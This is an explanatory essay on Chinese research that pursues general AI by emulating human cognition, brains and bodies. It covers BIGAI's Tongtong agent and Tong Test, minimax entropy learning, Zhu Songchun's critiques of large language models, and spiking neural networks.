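# Chinese research on emulating human cognition as a route to artificial general intelligence

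## What general AI and cognitive AI mean, and who in China works on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human skill at most cognitive tasks. Nobody knows for certain how to build it. The leading American companies and many Chinese ones are trying to build it with large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text. China also funds other approaches. At several state-backed institutes in Beijing, researchers model human reasoning and common sense, copy structures from the brain, or give learning machines a body, on the theory that human intelligence is the best available guide to building a general one. Outside readers of this research disagree about whether China's investment in it will affect who gets to AGI first if human-like cognition turns out to be the way there.

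Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which publishes the main English-language surveys of the field, argues that China is pursuing AGI by many routes at once while also spreading AI through its society. According to *China's AI Strategy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Chinese policymakers mainly want AI in wide use across the economy. A third view is that large models decide the AI race, so it should be measured by data, chips, talent and energy. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a CSET report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), describes this as the usual view of the race and rejects it.

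### One Chinese term, two English ones

Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed likely to annoy people. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, the general ability that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article, but Goertzel learned this only years later.

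Goertzel's colleague Pei Wang proposed a Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), 通用人工智能, which translates word for word as "general (or general-purpose) artificial intelligence". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, the analysts who did most of CSET's work on the subject, told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that Goertzel later admitted he preferred Wang's word order. He kept "AGI" because he feared people would misconstrue "GAI".

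The word order affects the meaning. In the English term, "artificial" modifies "general intelligence", a concept that comes from testing people. In the Chinese term, "general" modifies "artificial intelligence", and nothing in the phrase requires a resemblance to people. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, took this as a reason to drop "AGI". They thought the English term was too closely associated with consciousness, emotion and morality, and preferred "general AI", meaning software that works on its own in circumstances new to it, at a level that may be below, equal to or above the human one. CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu* is the English version of a January 2025 article about the director of one of the Beijing institutes. In a note, its translator explains choosing "general purpose AI" on the view that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI and not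 one that resembles human cognition.

But Hannas and Chang also told Kuo that writers use the two terms interchangeably in the thousands of Chinese documents their team had studied, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this in the abstract of *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence*, a Chinese journal article on generative AI. So CSET's own output supports both sides of the dispute.

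The meaning of 通用人工智能 matters most when an official uses the term. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English renderings of the term and quotes a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*, which describes an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition does not use human ability as a benchmark. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents an argument between a believer and a sceptic, who points out that ChatGPT had appeared a few months before the Politburo's statement and that the leaders may have had LLMs in mind. Readers of the online forum LessWrong discussed the same question in 2026, when the new five-year plan mentioned exploring paths to 通用人工智能.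 One commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* concluded that the meaning was "genuinely ambiguous".

That caution seems right for official texts, because a planner who writes only the six Chinese characters has not specified an English concept, and readers cannot tell from the phrase alone what the planner wants. It is excessive for scientific papers, since a researcher who adds "AGI" in brackets identifies the English concept he means.

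Even with an agreed translation, the concept would remain imprecise. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, Wang (2007) distinguishes several meanings of "general". One is the ability to solve every problem that humans can solve, and Wang observes that people who define AGI this way tend to see LLMs as the right path. Another is the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience, as he and Goertzel put it in 2007. A system of this second kind could start out quite incompetent. Chinese authors have the same problem. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of general AI"), Liu complains that technical writing on the subject has no consistent definition or measure.

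### Abilities, brains and bodies

Cognitive AI is research that aims to reproduce human mental abilities, such as reasoning, common sense and understanding other minds, whether or not it copies the brain. One example is Tongtong, a virtual little girl built at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, a scientist describes how Tongtong's world began as one small room with a desktop of toys, which the program learned to pick up, move and pile into shapes. Its makers then enlarged the world to a room for walking and dancing, later to a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine, and finally added parents and grandparents for Tongtong to interact with. This sequence roughly follows the order in which a child encounters these things.

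Brain-inspired AI (类脑智能) borrows structures or learning rules from neuroscience. The standard example is the spiking neural network, whose units send brief pulses over time, as biological neurons do, instead of the continuous values used in ordinary networks. In *China AI-Brain Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) distinguish a strong and a weak form. The strong form consists of accurate mathematical descriptions of brain processes, run on a computer. The weak form aims to reproduce a skill, such as intuitive reasoning or telling an object from its background, whether or not the algorithm resembles anything in the brain. Weak brain-inspired AI is hard to distinguish from cognitive AI, and CSET's later survey of the field grouped them together.

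Embodied AI (具身智能), such as a humanoid robot, learns and acts through a physical or simulated body in an environment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, argue that a machine that keeps perceiving, deciding and acting in a changing world can go on learning, while a model trained on a fixed dataset is limited to what that dataset contained. Hannas, Chang and colleagues, in *China’s Embodied AI*, report that China has embraced embodiment as a critical pathway to AGI.

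These approaches overlap a good deal. Tongtong has a simulated body, so it also counts as embodied AI, and a robot can run on a spiking network. Together, the approaches might be called the cognitive route to AGI. The obvious contrast is with LLMs, though whether that contrast is valid depends on what an LLM is.

### How an LLM learns, and whether it counts as cognitive AI

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* approaches 0. The training program then adjusts the network's billions or trillions of parameters to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nearly all current LLMs use the transformer,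 a design that Google engineers published in 2017. It can relate any two tokens in a passage, however far apart they are. This first stage produces a system that continues text. Developers then train it further on human judgements of its answers and on tasks that reward success, so that it follows instructions, reasons through problems and takes actions. "Large model" is a broader term that includes models that also handle images, sound and video.

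In the first endnote of its 2023 survey of Chinese research on emulating human cognition, CSET distinguishes brain-inspired AI, which draws on neuroscience to improve performance, from cognitive AI, which aims directly at human cognition and may or may not use neuroscience. It calls LLMs "an example of this latter approach", although they involve no theory of how people think.

Taken literally, the definition does include LLMs, because their developers want human abilities without feeling bound to imitate biology. Some Chinese usage fits this reading: Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who has designed several LLMs, titled a set of slides about them *大模型时代的认知智能*, "Cognitive intelligence in the era of large models". But in the body of the same survey, CSET describes an unresolved debate between advocates of machine learning, with their successful LLMs, and proponents of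 "cognitive or neuroscience-based approaches". That contrast would make little sense if LLMs were themselves cognitive AI.

In his introduction, Wang sorts AGI projects by whether they try to duplicate human behaviour, function or structure. He lists ChatGPT under behaviour, cognitive architectures (designed arrangements of components such as memory, reasoning and perception) under function, and brain simulations under structure. By this classification, an LLM differs from a project like Tongtong in what its makers specify beforehand. An LLM's first training objective is only to predict the next token, and if the model comes to reason, it does so without a reasoning module designed by its makers. Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's director, points to the same difference when he objects that large models have no cognitive architecture.

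There is also a practical reason to exclude LLMs from cognitive AI. If they counted, almost every AI laboratory in the world would be doing cognitive AI, and asking what China gains from investing in it would be the same as asking what anyone gains from investing in AI. A model trained on next-token prediction could still acquire the abilities that cognitive researchers try to design, but only tests of the model, not the definition, can show whether it has.

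### Huang Tiejun's three paths

Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has offered a simple map of the possibilities. As Hannas and colleagues summarise it, he names three paths to AGI:

- information models, which depend on big data and big computing power, as LLMs do;
- embodied models, which learn through reinforcement, meaning by trial, error and reward in an environment;
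- brain emulation, which tries to reproduce the workings of a biological brain in a machine.

In 2023 Huang described LLMs as a "static" kind of emergence, in which abilities arise from a fixed body of data. He said that brain-inspired systems have complex dynamics and that embodied systems gain new abilities by interacting with their surroundings. He expected AGI to need all three together.

His emphasis has since moved. In a 2026 interview, translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he says that people have found the path that works, the transformer plus next-token prediction, and that the priority now is engineering and scale. He also says that AGI already exists to a certain extent, if the word means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as people do, but he considers the question open if AGI requires self-awareness. BAAI's own evidence for next-token prediction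 is Emu3, a model that treats text, images and video all as tokens to predict. The academy also adapted Emu3 to predict robot actions, and Huang reports that it did as well as models designed for robotics on CALVIN, a benchmark of long robotic manipulation tasks. If that result extends to robots in general, the embodied path would become part of the information path. Huang's three paths are still useful for sorting the research, though they may be a less reliable guide to his current views.

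The map leaves out brain-computer interfaces, which Hannas and colleagues in 2022 treated as a main area of Chinese work alongside machine learning and brain-inspired AI. BIGAI is also hard to place on it. The embodied path is the nearest match, because Tongtong learns by acting in simulated rooms. But BIGAI also wants to build values and a cognitive architecture into the machine, and Huang associates human-designed intelligence with the years before 2018.

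### The institutions

The five main institutions are all in Beijing, where CSET found the greatest concentration of this research. BIGAI is a state-backed institute set up in late 2020 to build software that "emulates or surpasses human cognition" (CSET, *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*). Zhu returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to run it.

BAAI is a separate body, despite the similar name. It dates from 2018 and works on large models, brain simulation and embodied AI. In *Huang Tiejun* (2025), published by Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, Huang describes BAAI's job as doing what universities can't do and companies are reluctant to do.

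The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) is a centre for brain-inspired AI and also develops LLMs. Zeng Yi, a researcher there, is building a platform for general AI out of spiking neural networks.

Tsinghua University's researchers include Tang Jie, who founded the LLM company Zhipu, but the university also has an older tradition of distrusting any single method. Tsinghua's Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) argued in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward third-generation AI") that neither rule-based reasoning nor neural networks could reach human intelligence alone and that the field would have to combine them.

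Peking University is BIGAI's closest partner. The two founded a national laboratory for general AI in 2023, according to the World Robot Conference's BIGAI brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* (2026). Zhu is dean of the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and has run special AGI classes at the university and at Tsinghua since 2021. As of early 2025 his vice dean was Huang Tiejun, who now thinks next-token prediction is the path to AGI, whereas Zhu thinks it is a dead end.

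## Zhu Songchun's case for small data, big tasks and built-in values

Zhu helped to start the approach he now criticises. In 2004 he co-founded the Lotus Hill Institute in his home town, Ezhou in Hubei province, to build large sets of labelled images for computer vision. By 2010 he had shut it down, because he no longer believed that datasets and machine learning alone could produce intelligence. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet photo-labelling competition, and deep learning took over the field. "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded," he wrote to David Mumford, the mathematician who supervised his doctorate at Harvard. Thao and Ngo (2025) quote the remark in *‘I have to do it’*, a profile that draws heavily on one in *The Guardian*.

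### From Los Angeles to Beijing

Zhu taught at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), for 18 years, and US federal agencies helped fund his research. Tatlow (2023), in *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions*, an investigation for *Newsweek*, counted at least $30 million in grants for projects he led. Two of these grants, worth $1.2 million together, came from the Office of Naval Research in 2021, the year after he moved to China. In January 2024 Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives demanded documents from UCLA, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department. The announcement by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) repeats *Newsweek*'s finding that he had joined a Chinese talent programme while still receiving American funding. McKenzie (2024), in *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist*, reports that the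 National Science Foundation had told *Newsweek* it learned of the risks only towards the end of his funding, and that the Defense Department had said many other researchers worked on the same grants.

According to Thao and Ngo, Zhu had several reasons to leave the United States. An earlier grant from Huawei had drawn suspicion and made funding harder to find, relations with China were getting worse, and his daughter was going to skate for China at the 2022 Olympics. He also had an offer from China. "They are giving me resources that I could never get in the United States," he told a friend before flying to Beijing in August 2020. The city government agreed to fund BIGAI, and people close to Zhu told *The Guardian* that he had received several hundred million dollars for research in the five years since. That is a lot for an academic programme, but very little next to what the large American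 companies spend on computing. CSET found that BIGAI chooses not to compete with them on very large language models.

### What the pixels leave out

The theory behind BIGAI is older than the institute. Zhu set it out at length in *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao et al., 2020), written with ten colleagues from UCLA and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT. A typical vision system of that time learned from a huge number of labelled pictures to do one narrow job, such as naming the main object in a photograph. Zhu and his colleagues called this "big data for small tasks" and proposed the reverse, "small data for big tasks", in which a single system would have enough common sense to do many different things after very little training.

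Zhu and his coauthors use one photograph of a domestic scene as their main example. A person looking at it can tell that water is about to come out of the kettle, and that somebody stood the ketchup bottle upside down so that gravity would bring the ketchup to the cap. The viewer can also tell that there must be a glass table under the dog, since otherwise the dog would be hanging in the air. The photograph doesn't show the water or the person's intention, and the table is barely visible. The authors compare such things to dark matter, which physicists can't see but must assume to explain what they do see.

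They name five kinds of "dark" knowledge, each building on the ones before it. The first is causality, which means noticing that one event brings about another and that objects have states which change, as when a full cup becomes an empty one. Causality applied to the material world gives intuitive physics, such as the judgement that a pile of stones is about to topple. Physics supports functionality, the understanding of what a person can do with an object. The fourth is intent, which the observer has to infer when other people are in the scene. The fifth is utility, or what an agent prefers, which decides how it uses everything else it knows.

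This approach might require less data. Chairs, for example, come in so many shapes that a program that learns them by appearance needs a great many examples. A program that can work out whether a person could sit on an object might need only a few, and it would also recognise a tree stump as a possible seat. Zhu and colleagues add that human vision seems to work like this. Someone making tea uses a single visual system to find the kettle, guide the hand and plan the next step. They also look at a mug differently depending on whether they plan to grip it by the body or the handle.

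This was a fair criticism of the image classifiers of the 2010s. It fits LLMs less well, because a single LLM trained on enormous data can do a great many tasks. Zhu still describes ChatGPT as big data for small tasks. His collaborators were more careful in a later paper, where they granted that LLMs generalise across tasks within language but objected that they were confined to it. The remaining objection concerns where LLMs' abilities come from and how far they extend beyond language.

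### Three conditions and an architecture

In a television interview reported by Geopolitechs, Zhu complained that most people use "AGI" as a fundraising term. By his own definition, which he has stuck to, an AGI must be able to do unlimited tasks, set tasks for itself, and be driven by values.

The argument for the first condition is that if a hundred tasks aren't enough to make a system general, it is hard to see why one more would be, and the same goes for any larger number. People handle situations that nobody listed for them in advance. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), written at BIGAI and Peking University, concludes that no finite list of tasks is enough.

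The second condition follows fairly naturally from this, since nobody can write instructions for unlimited situations. Peng and colleagues imagine a household robot that comes across a crying baby on the floor, or a hundred-dollar bill beside a spilled cup of coffee. The robot should help the baby and should not throw the money out with the rubbish, whether or not its training included either case. In the January 2025 interview that CSET translated, Zhu uses an everyday Chinese phrase for this, "seeing what needs to be done". But a machine that chooses its own tasks needs values to base its choices on. Nobody told the robot to pick up the baby, so it will do so only if it cares, in some functional sense, about the baby's distress.

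Zhu's group has since formalized this in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes any agent as a point in a space with three parts. *U* is the agent's set of skills, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ. Each skill is a function that takes in a scene and returns something useful, such as the names of the objects in it. *V* is the agent's set of values, with a dimension for each need, such as health, wealth or peace. *C* is the cognitive architecture that connects *U* and *V*. The scheme also relies on the parse graph, a diagram of a scene with things as nodes and relations as links, such as "the pot is on the stove".

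Suppose the agent enters a room where a cup is standing on the very edge of a table. It would then go through these steps:

1. A value selector in *C* picks the value that matters now, here safety.
2. A skill selector picks the skills that bear on it, such as recognising objects and predicting falls.
3. With those skills the agent draws a parse graph of the room as it is, with the cup on the edge.
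4. It draws a second graph of the room as it should be, with the cup in the middle of the table.
5. The path from the first graph to the second is the task, and an action policy carries it out.

All three parts grow with experience. Values start with the agent's own needs, such as safety and comfort, then extend to relations with other individuals, such as reputation and responsibility, and finally to the good of a group. Skills develop alongside values, because an agent that begins to care about its reputation has a reason to learn what others are thinking.

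Zhu's best argument for putting so much weight on *C* is that different animals have different cognitive architectures, and no amount of extra data will take an animal beyond what its architecture allows. He made this argument in a July 2026 interview with Xiaojing (2026), *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* ("Zhu Songchun: China's AI industry should not be led astray by 'Musk faith'"). He added that a person doesn't acquire general ability by getting a huge number of exam papers in advance without building up any structure of knowledge.

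The comparison with animals shows that architecture matters, but not that the transformer is a bad architecture. Only evidence about what transformers can learn could settle that. A separate weakness of the framework is that it rules out very little. He and colleagues say it can accommodate most existing learning methods, with an image classifier as one skill in *U* and trial-and-error learning as part of *C*. By the same logic, an LLM could be another skill. At this level of generality, the framework looks more like a language for describing agents, which can still be useful, than a theory that an experiment might refute.

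### Minimax entropy learning

An experiment gives stronger support to the case for small data. The experiment uses a method that Zhu developed in the 1990s with Mumford and the statistician Ying Nian Wu, originally to describe textures in images.

The aim is to find a probability distribution *p*(*x*) that captures the pattern in a few examples and assumes nothing else. A set of measurements, called filters and written *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, records features of each example. The learner requires *p* to reproduce the average value of each filter in the examples. Many distributions will do that, so it takes the one with the greatest entropy, −∫ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) d*x*, which measures how spread out or random a distribution is. The solution always has the same form:

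*p*(*x*) = (1/*Z*) exp[−(*λ*₁*H*₁(*x*) + *λ*₂*H*₂(*x*) + …)]

In this "max" half of minimax, the learner adjusts each weight *λ* until the averages match, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one.

The "min" half is the rule for choosing filters. Let *p*\* be the true distribution behind the examples. Because *p* and *p*\* agree on the average of every chosen filter, the usual measure of the distance between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) reduces to the entropy of *p* minus the entropy of *p*\*. The learner can't change the second term, so the best set of filters is the one that minimizes the entropy of *p*, meaning the one that constrains the pattern most tightly.

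A simplified puzzle illustrates both halves. Each row has three panels, and the third always holds as many shapes as the first two together, while the colours follow no rule. A useful filter is *H* = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − *n*₃)², where each *n* is the number of shapes in a panel. It equals zero in every complete row, so it is very informative and the learner keeps it. A colour filter would be uninformative, so the learner drops it and leaves colour random. If the first two panels of the last row hold two shapes and one shape, an answer with three shapes gives *H* = 0 and gets the highest probability. An answer with five gives *H* = 4, and its probability is multiplied by exp(−4*λ*).

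Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tried the method on three kinds of intelligence-test problem in *Human-level few-shot concept induction through minimax entropy learning*, a *Science Advances* paper with Zhu as last author. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the solver picks the missing last figure of a three-by-three grid from eight options. In Machine Number Sense, the solver finds the arithmetic that links the numbers in two diagrams and uses it to fill a gap in a third. One diagram contains numbers that satisfy 93/31 × 7 + 22 = 43. The third task is to find the odd one out of four pictures.

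The program had no training set and started from scratch on each problem, using only the examples given. The team compared it with three neural networks for relational reasoning (WReN, CoPINet and SCL) and a transformer, all of which first learned from labelled problems. The original Raven's dataset has 42,000 of these for training. After training, WReN solved 29% of the Raven's problems and SCL 86%, but the networks solved only about 20% of the number problems. They also did far worse when the test problems were harder or easier than the ones they had trained on. For a human comparison, the team collected 300 valid responses from volunteers for each task. The program beat most of the volunteers on Raven's Matrices and still outperformed people on the hardest number problems.

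Zhang and colleagues also switched off parts of their program to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the program | Raven's Matrices | Number problems | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits its filters, but selects and weights them at random | 24.2% | 30.2% | 24.8% |
| Also selects the best filters | 89.3% | 76.3% | – |
| Full program | 97.6% | 81.9% | 98.2% |

Most of the gain comes from choosing the right filters, as expected from the theory. But optimising the selection properly proved extremely unstable, so the team used a cruder method than the theory's and kept the filters that fitted the examples closely enough.

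This is a real success for small data, but people built in much of what the program would otherwise have had to learn. Off-the-shelf software first turned each picture into a list of objects with a type, size, colour and position. The researchers also decided in advance that the program would look for linear relations in the Raven's and odd-one-out problems, and for arithmetic expressions of two to six terms in the number problems. A defender of Zhu could reasonably reply that children don't start from nothing either, and Zhang and colleagues themselves ask what built-in biases let children solve such puzzles. But then somebody has to find the right biases for each new domain. Zhang and colleagues accept that their mostly linear filters can't capture complex physical concepts or social dynamics, which *Dark, Beyond Deep* argued that machines should understand.

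The experiment also doesn't show that deep learning can't do this. No LLM was among the rivals. A later project went back to neural networks and trained them first on simplified versions of abstract puzzles. The summary in Peking University's *Mental bootstrapping enables human-level concept learning in self-supervised deep models* covers 12 datasets and reports that the networks applied what they had learned to harder problems, reaching or passing human accuracy. The failures of 2024 seem to have had more to do with how those particular networks were trained than with any limit on networks in general.

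### The Tong Test

If general intelligence means handling unlimited tasks, an ordinary benchmark with a fixed list of questions can't measure it. BIGAI's alternative is the Tong Test, named after the first character of 通用 ("general"). Peng and colleagues define a task as a starting state paired with a target state, such as an empty cup and a full one. A computer can then sample endless new pairs and build a three-dimensional virtual scene for each. It makes new scenes for every test so that nobody can prepare for them.

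The test covers five abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each has five levels, which the team based on infant developmental milestones, expert judgement and the history of AI. Values form a sixth dimension, also with five levels, which run from bodily needs and survival through emotional and social values to the values of a group. An agent receives a level in each dimension, set by the hardest tasks it can complete, and no overall score.

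The examiners test values differently. They put the agent in a scene, give it no goal and watch what it does. If it moves a cup away from the edge of a table, they count that as evidence that it values safety. The test is ingenious, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. An agent that had learned to tidy cups for some other reason would behave the same way, and a designer who knew what the examiners were looking for could train an agent to do it.

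The paper proposes the test and describes the platform but doesn't report a score for any system. The NESS (2023), a sceptics' society, wrote on its blog that the paper lists features an AGI would have to show but doesn't provide an operational test. Ben Goertzel was sympathetic but cautious. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, he calls standard environments of this kind useful "tools to play with", but says general intelligence isn't a quantity like temperature that the right instrument could measure exactly.

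### Tongtong

The test was meant for Tongtong, the virtual little girl BIGAI unveiled in 2024. Her world is a physics simulation that grew from a desktop of toys to a family apartment. She learns continuously and, according to Zhu, makes her own plans based on her own desires.

Her reported age has gone up since. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Zhu wrote that the Tong Test showed her intelligence to be that of a three- or four-year-old. A *Science* feature that September, which appears in PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), described her as a six-year-old who could negotiate for a better outcome. In March 2026, BIGAI released version 3.0, which upgraded her spatial, cognitive and social abilities, along with TongBrain, software that is supposed to give physical robots the same kind of mind.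 By June, according to Zhu (2026) in *朱松纯：科技与人文深度融合，AI让生活更精彩* ("Deep integration of technology and the humanities: AI makes life more wonderful"), she had improved in eight areas of ability, moved into a simulated "AI town" and was at the level of a five- or six-year-old.

All these ages come from Zhu or institutes he helps run. Xiaojing specifies that Tongtong reaches the level of a five- or six-year-old in some abilities and by the team's own measure. The coverage in *Science* isn't independent confirmation either. An earlier feature, which BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* reprints in full, ends with a note that BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute supported it. The reported ages also don't rise steadily, going from six in September 2025 to "five to six" the following June.

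The public accounts show only that Tongtong can recognise and handle objects in a simulated home, do household chores there, and choose some of her tasks without instructions. This is a working example of Zhu's second condition, but in a world that his own team designed, whereas a real six-year-old copes with places that weren't built for her. An age level would mean much more if outsiders had run the test, published the tasks and tried them on other systems, including LLM agents.

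### Whose values

Zhu sees values as a way both to give a machine reasons to act and to keep it safe. At a conference on AI safety in 2023, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asked him how people could keep such agents in check. Zhu said they should widen an agent's abilities and values gradually, as engineers first confine robots to a "cage" and then slowly give them more freedom. According to BIGAI, he added that people can understand, and therefore control, an architecture they can write down explicitly. He also hopes that agents able to model other minds will arrive at something like the golden rule. He considers the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming's "teachings of the heart" crucial to guiding AGI towards behaviour that benefits people. These teachings hold that the reality people see depends on how their minds perceive it.

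CSET's analysts think that building in values would also help the Communist Party control AI. If engineers can write a value system, a government can edit it, and Zhu, a member of the national committee of the state's main political advisory body, presents his work as part of a Chinese path to modernisation. There is also a hint of this in the theory. When He and colleagues give examples of the highest level of values, they choose "democracy, civilization, and the rule of law", all of which are on the Party's official list of twelve core socialist values.

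Zhu's group describes its intentions differently. Peng and colleagues want a machine to follow the values of human society rather than those of "specific individuals or organizations", and He and colleagues allow for agents that rank values differently because of their upbringing or culture. Peng and colleagues also call for systems outside the agent to restrain it. These papers read like attempts to explain motivation, and they draw on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Most of the values in them are things like comfort, tidiness and a good reputation.

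The two readings are compatible. The mathematics doesn't specify whose values go into *V*, so it matters who chooses them, and a publicly funded institute in Beijing won't make the final decision. The Party doesn't need Zhu's architecture to promote its values, though, because China's rules on generative AI have required ordinary chatbots to uphold the core socialist values since 2023. His approach might instill those values more deeply, and a machine designed to pursue the approved outcome would need less filtering than one that only avoids forbidden sentences.

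Zhu's safety argument depends on people being able to read the agent's values. But Peng and colleagues say that these values may be explicit, implicit or a mixture, and that the agent could learn them from human preferences. If a neural network learned them this way, they would be about as hard to read as anything else inside it.

### The speeches of July 2026

On 19 July 2026 Zhu spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's biggest AI trade event, for the first time since 2019. He began with the politics and finance of the AI boom, then discussed his team's research and how people might live alongside intelligent machines. He described the boom as a trio played by Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington. In his account, companies need finance, investors need a story about growth and the US government needs an advantage over China, so all three gain from the belief that AGI is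 close and can be reached only with enormous computing power. Even if the bubble bursts, he argued, the United States will keep the data centres, power supply and talent that the world's money has paid for.

In the published text of his speech, Zhu names three errors that help to promote the story. The first is equating large models with AGI. In his view, an LLM only matches statistical patterns in language and has no real understanding of causes. The second is the scaling law, which he takes to be the belief that AGI will emerge by itself from more data, parameters and computing power. The third is the claim that AI might wipe out humanity. He regards this largely as a way for start-ups to make their products sound powerful, though he grants that safety and regulation matter.

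He was milder in the interview with Xiaojing, saying that large models are useful for conversation, writing and help with code, that China needs its own chips, and that bubbles can leave good infrastructure behind. But he denies that usefulness proves anything about the route to AGI. He divides innovation into five layers (philosophy, mathematical framework, model, algorithm and execution) and thinks the industry works almost entirely on the last two. He says the final barrier is social intelligence, which means working out what people intend, reading between the lines and knowing who is responsible for what. He claims that every large model fails completely at this. He offered no test results for that claim, and large models have kept improving since he began making such criticisms.

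Zhu has a stake in the race himself. Thao and Ngo note that in a proposal to the political advisory body, he called advanced AI the commanding heights of international competition for the next 10 to 20 years and compared its impact to that of the atomic bomb. He now accuses Washington of telling much the same story, which was useful to him when he needed support for BIGAI. Neither his motives nor the companies' motives determine whether their technical arguments are right. But Xiaojing points out that Tongtong has yet to prove its commercial value, and leaves open whether Zhu's route is foresight or an academic bet.

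## The case for copying the brain: spiking networks, neuromorphic chips and brain simulation

Zhu mainly criticizes LLMs for having no cognitive architecture. Scientists who want to copy the brain complain more about energy and memory. LLMs use huge amounts of electricity, and their parameters stop changing when training ends. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and keeps learning for decades, mostly without losing what it already knew.

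In *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence* (2023), Xu Bo of CASIA and Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai, call LLMs a feasible approach to AGI and say that nobody has found an upper limit to the models' abilities. But they worry about how much computing power and energy LLMs need. Training a model at that time meant adjusting some 100 billion parameters over a trillion tokens, and answering users' questions takes even more energy in the long run because it never stops. They cite an estimate that running Google's searches through ChatGPT would take more than 4 million Nvidia A100 chips. The brain, with its 86 billion neurons, does harder things on less power than most laptops use.

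Xu and Poo think engineers should borrow both the brain's wiring and its learning rules. They argue that the wiring is efficient because the brain combines many types of neuron and connects them selectively, whereas deep learning mostly relies on adding more neurons, layers and connections. In the brain, each synapse (the junction between two neurons) changes its strength according to the activity around it, and chemicals such as dopamine influence how easily many synapses change at once. LLMs learn by backpropagation, which works back through every layer from the error in the output to calculate how much each parameter contributed. Xu and Poo consider backpropagation resource-intensive and hope that rules closer to biology could improve or even replace it.

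The energy comparison overstates the brain's advantage a little. Evolution supplied the brain's basic wiring, as Xu and Poo acknowledge, and the 20 watts don't include that. A brain also serves one person, while a company can run copies of a trained model for millions. Low power would make AGI cheaper, but wouldn't necessarily make it possible. The point about learning seems more important to me, because a machine that can't learn anything new after it leaves the laboratory lacks an ability that every person has.

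Zeng Yi's ambitions go further. Hannas and colleagues quote a 2016 review in which he and two coauthors set the goal of reproducing all human cognitive functions by brain-inspired means and eventually surpassing human-level intelligence. The same year, Poo, Xu and a colleague complained that AI lacked generality, because a skill learned for one task didn't carry over to others. That was a reasonable description at the time, but by 2023 Xu and Poo were crediting LLMs with "amazing generalization ability". The arguments about energy use and lifelong learning are therefore the stronger parts of the case for copying the brain.

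### How a spiking neuron works

A unit in an ordinary neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number, such as 0.37, every time the network runs. A spiking neuron keeps a running total, its membrane potential *V*, and stays silent until the total reaches a threshold. The most common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

*V*(*t*) = *λV*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the input at step *t*, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the old potential leak away. When *V* reaches the threshold, the neuron sends a spike and *V* drops back to zero.

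Suppose *λ* is 0.9 and the threshold is 1. With a steady input of 0.3, the potential goes 0.3, 0.57, 0.813, 1.03, so the neuron fires at the fourth step and at every fourth step after that. A stronger input of 0.5 makes it fire more often, at every third step. A weak input of 0.09 never makes it fire, however long it lasts, because the potential levels off below the threshold, at 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, where each step's leak cancels the input.

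Spiking networks save energy because a neuron has nothing to compute when no spike arrives. When a spike does arrive, its value is 1, so the neuron only has to add the connection's weight, with no multiplication. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI, can't take much advantage of this because it runs on a fixed clock and still processes the zeros that represent the absence of a spike. Neuromorphic chips can, because they keep memory next to the circuits that calculate, and those circuits stay idle until a spike arrives.

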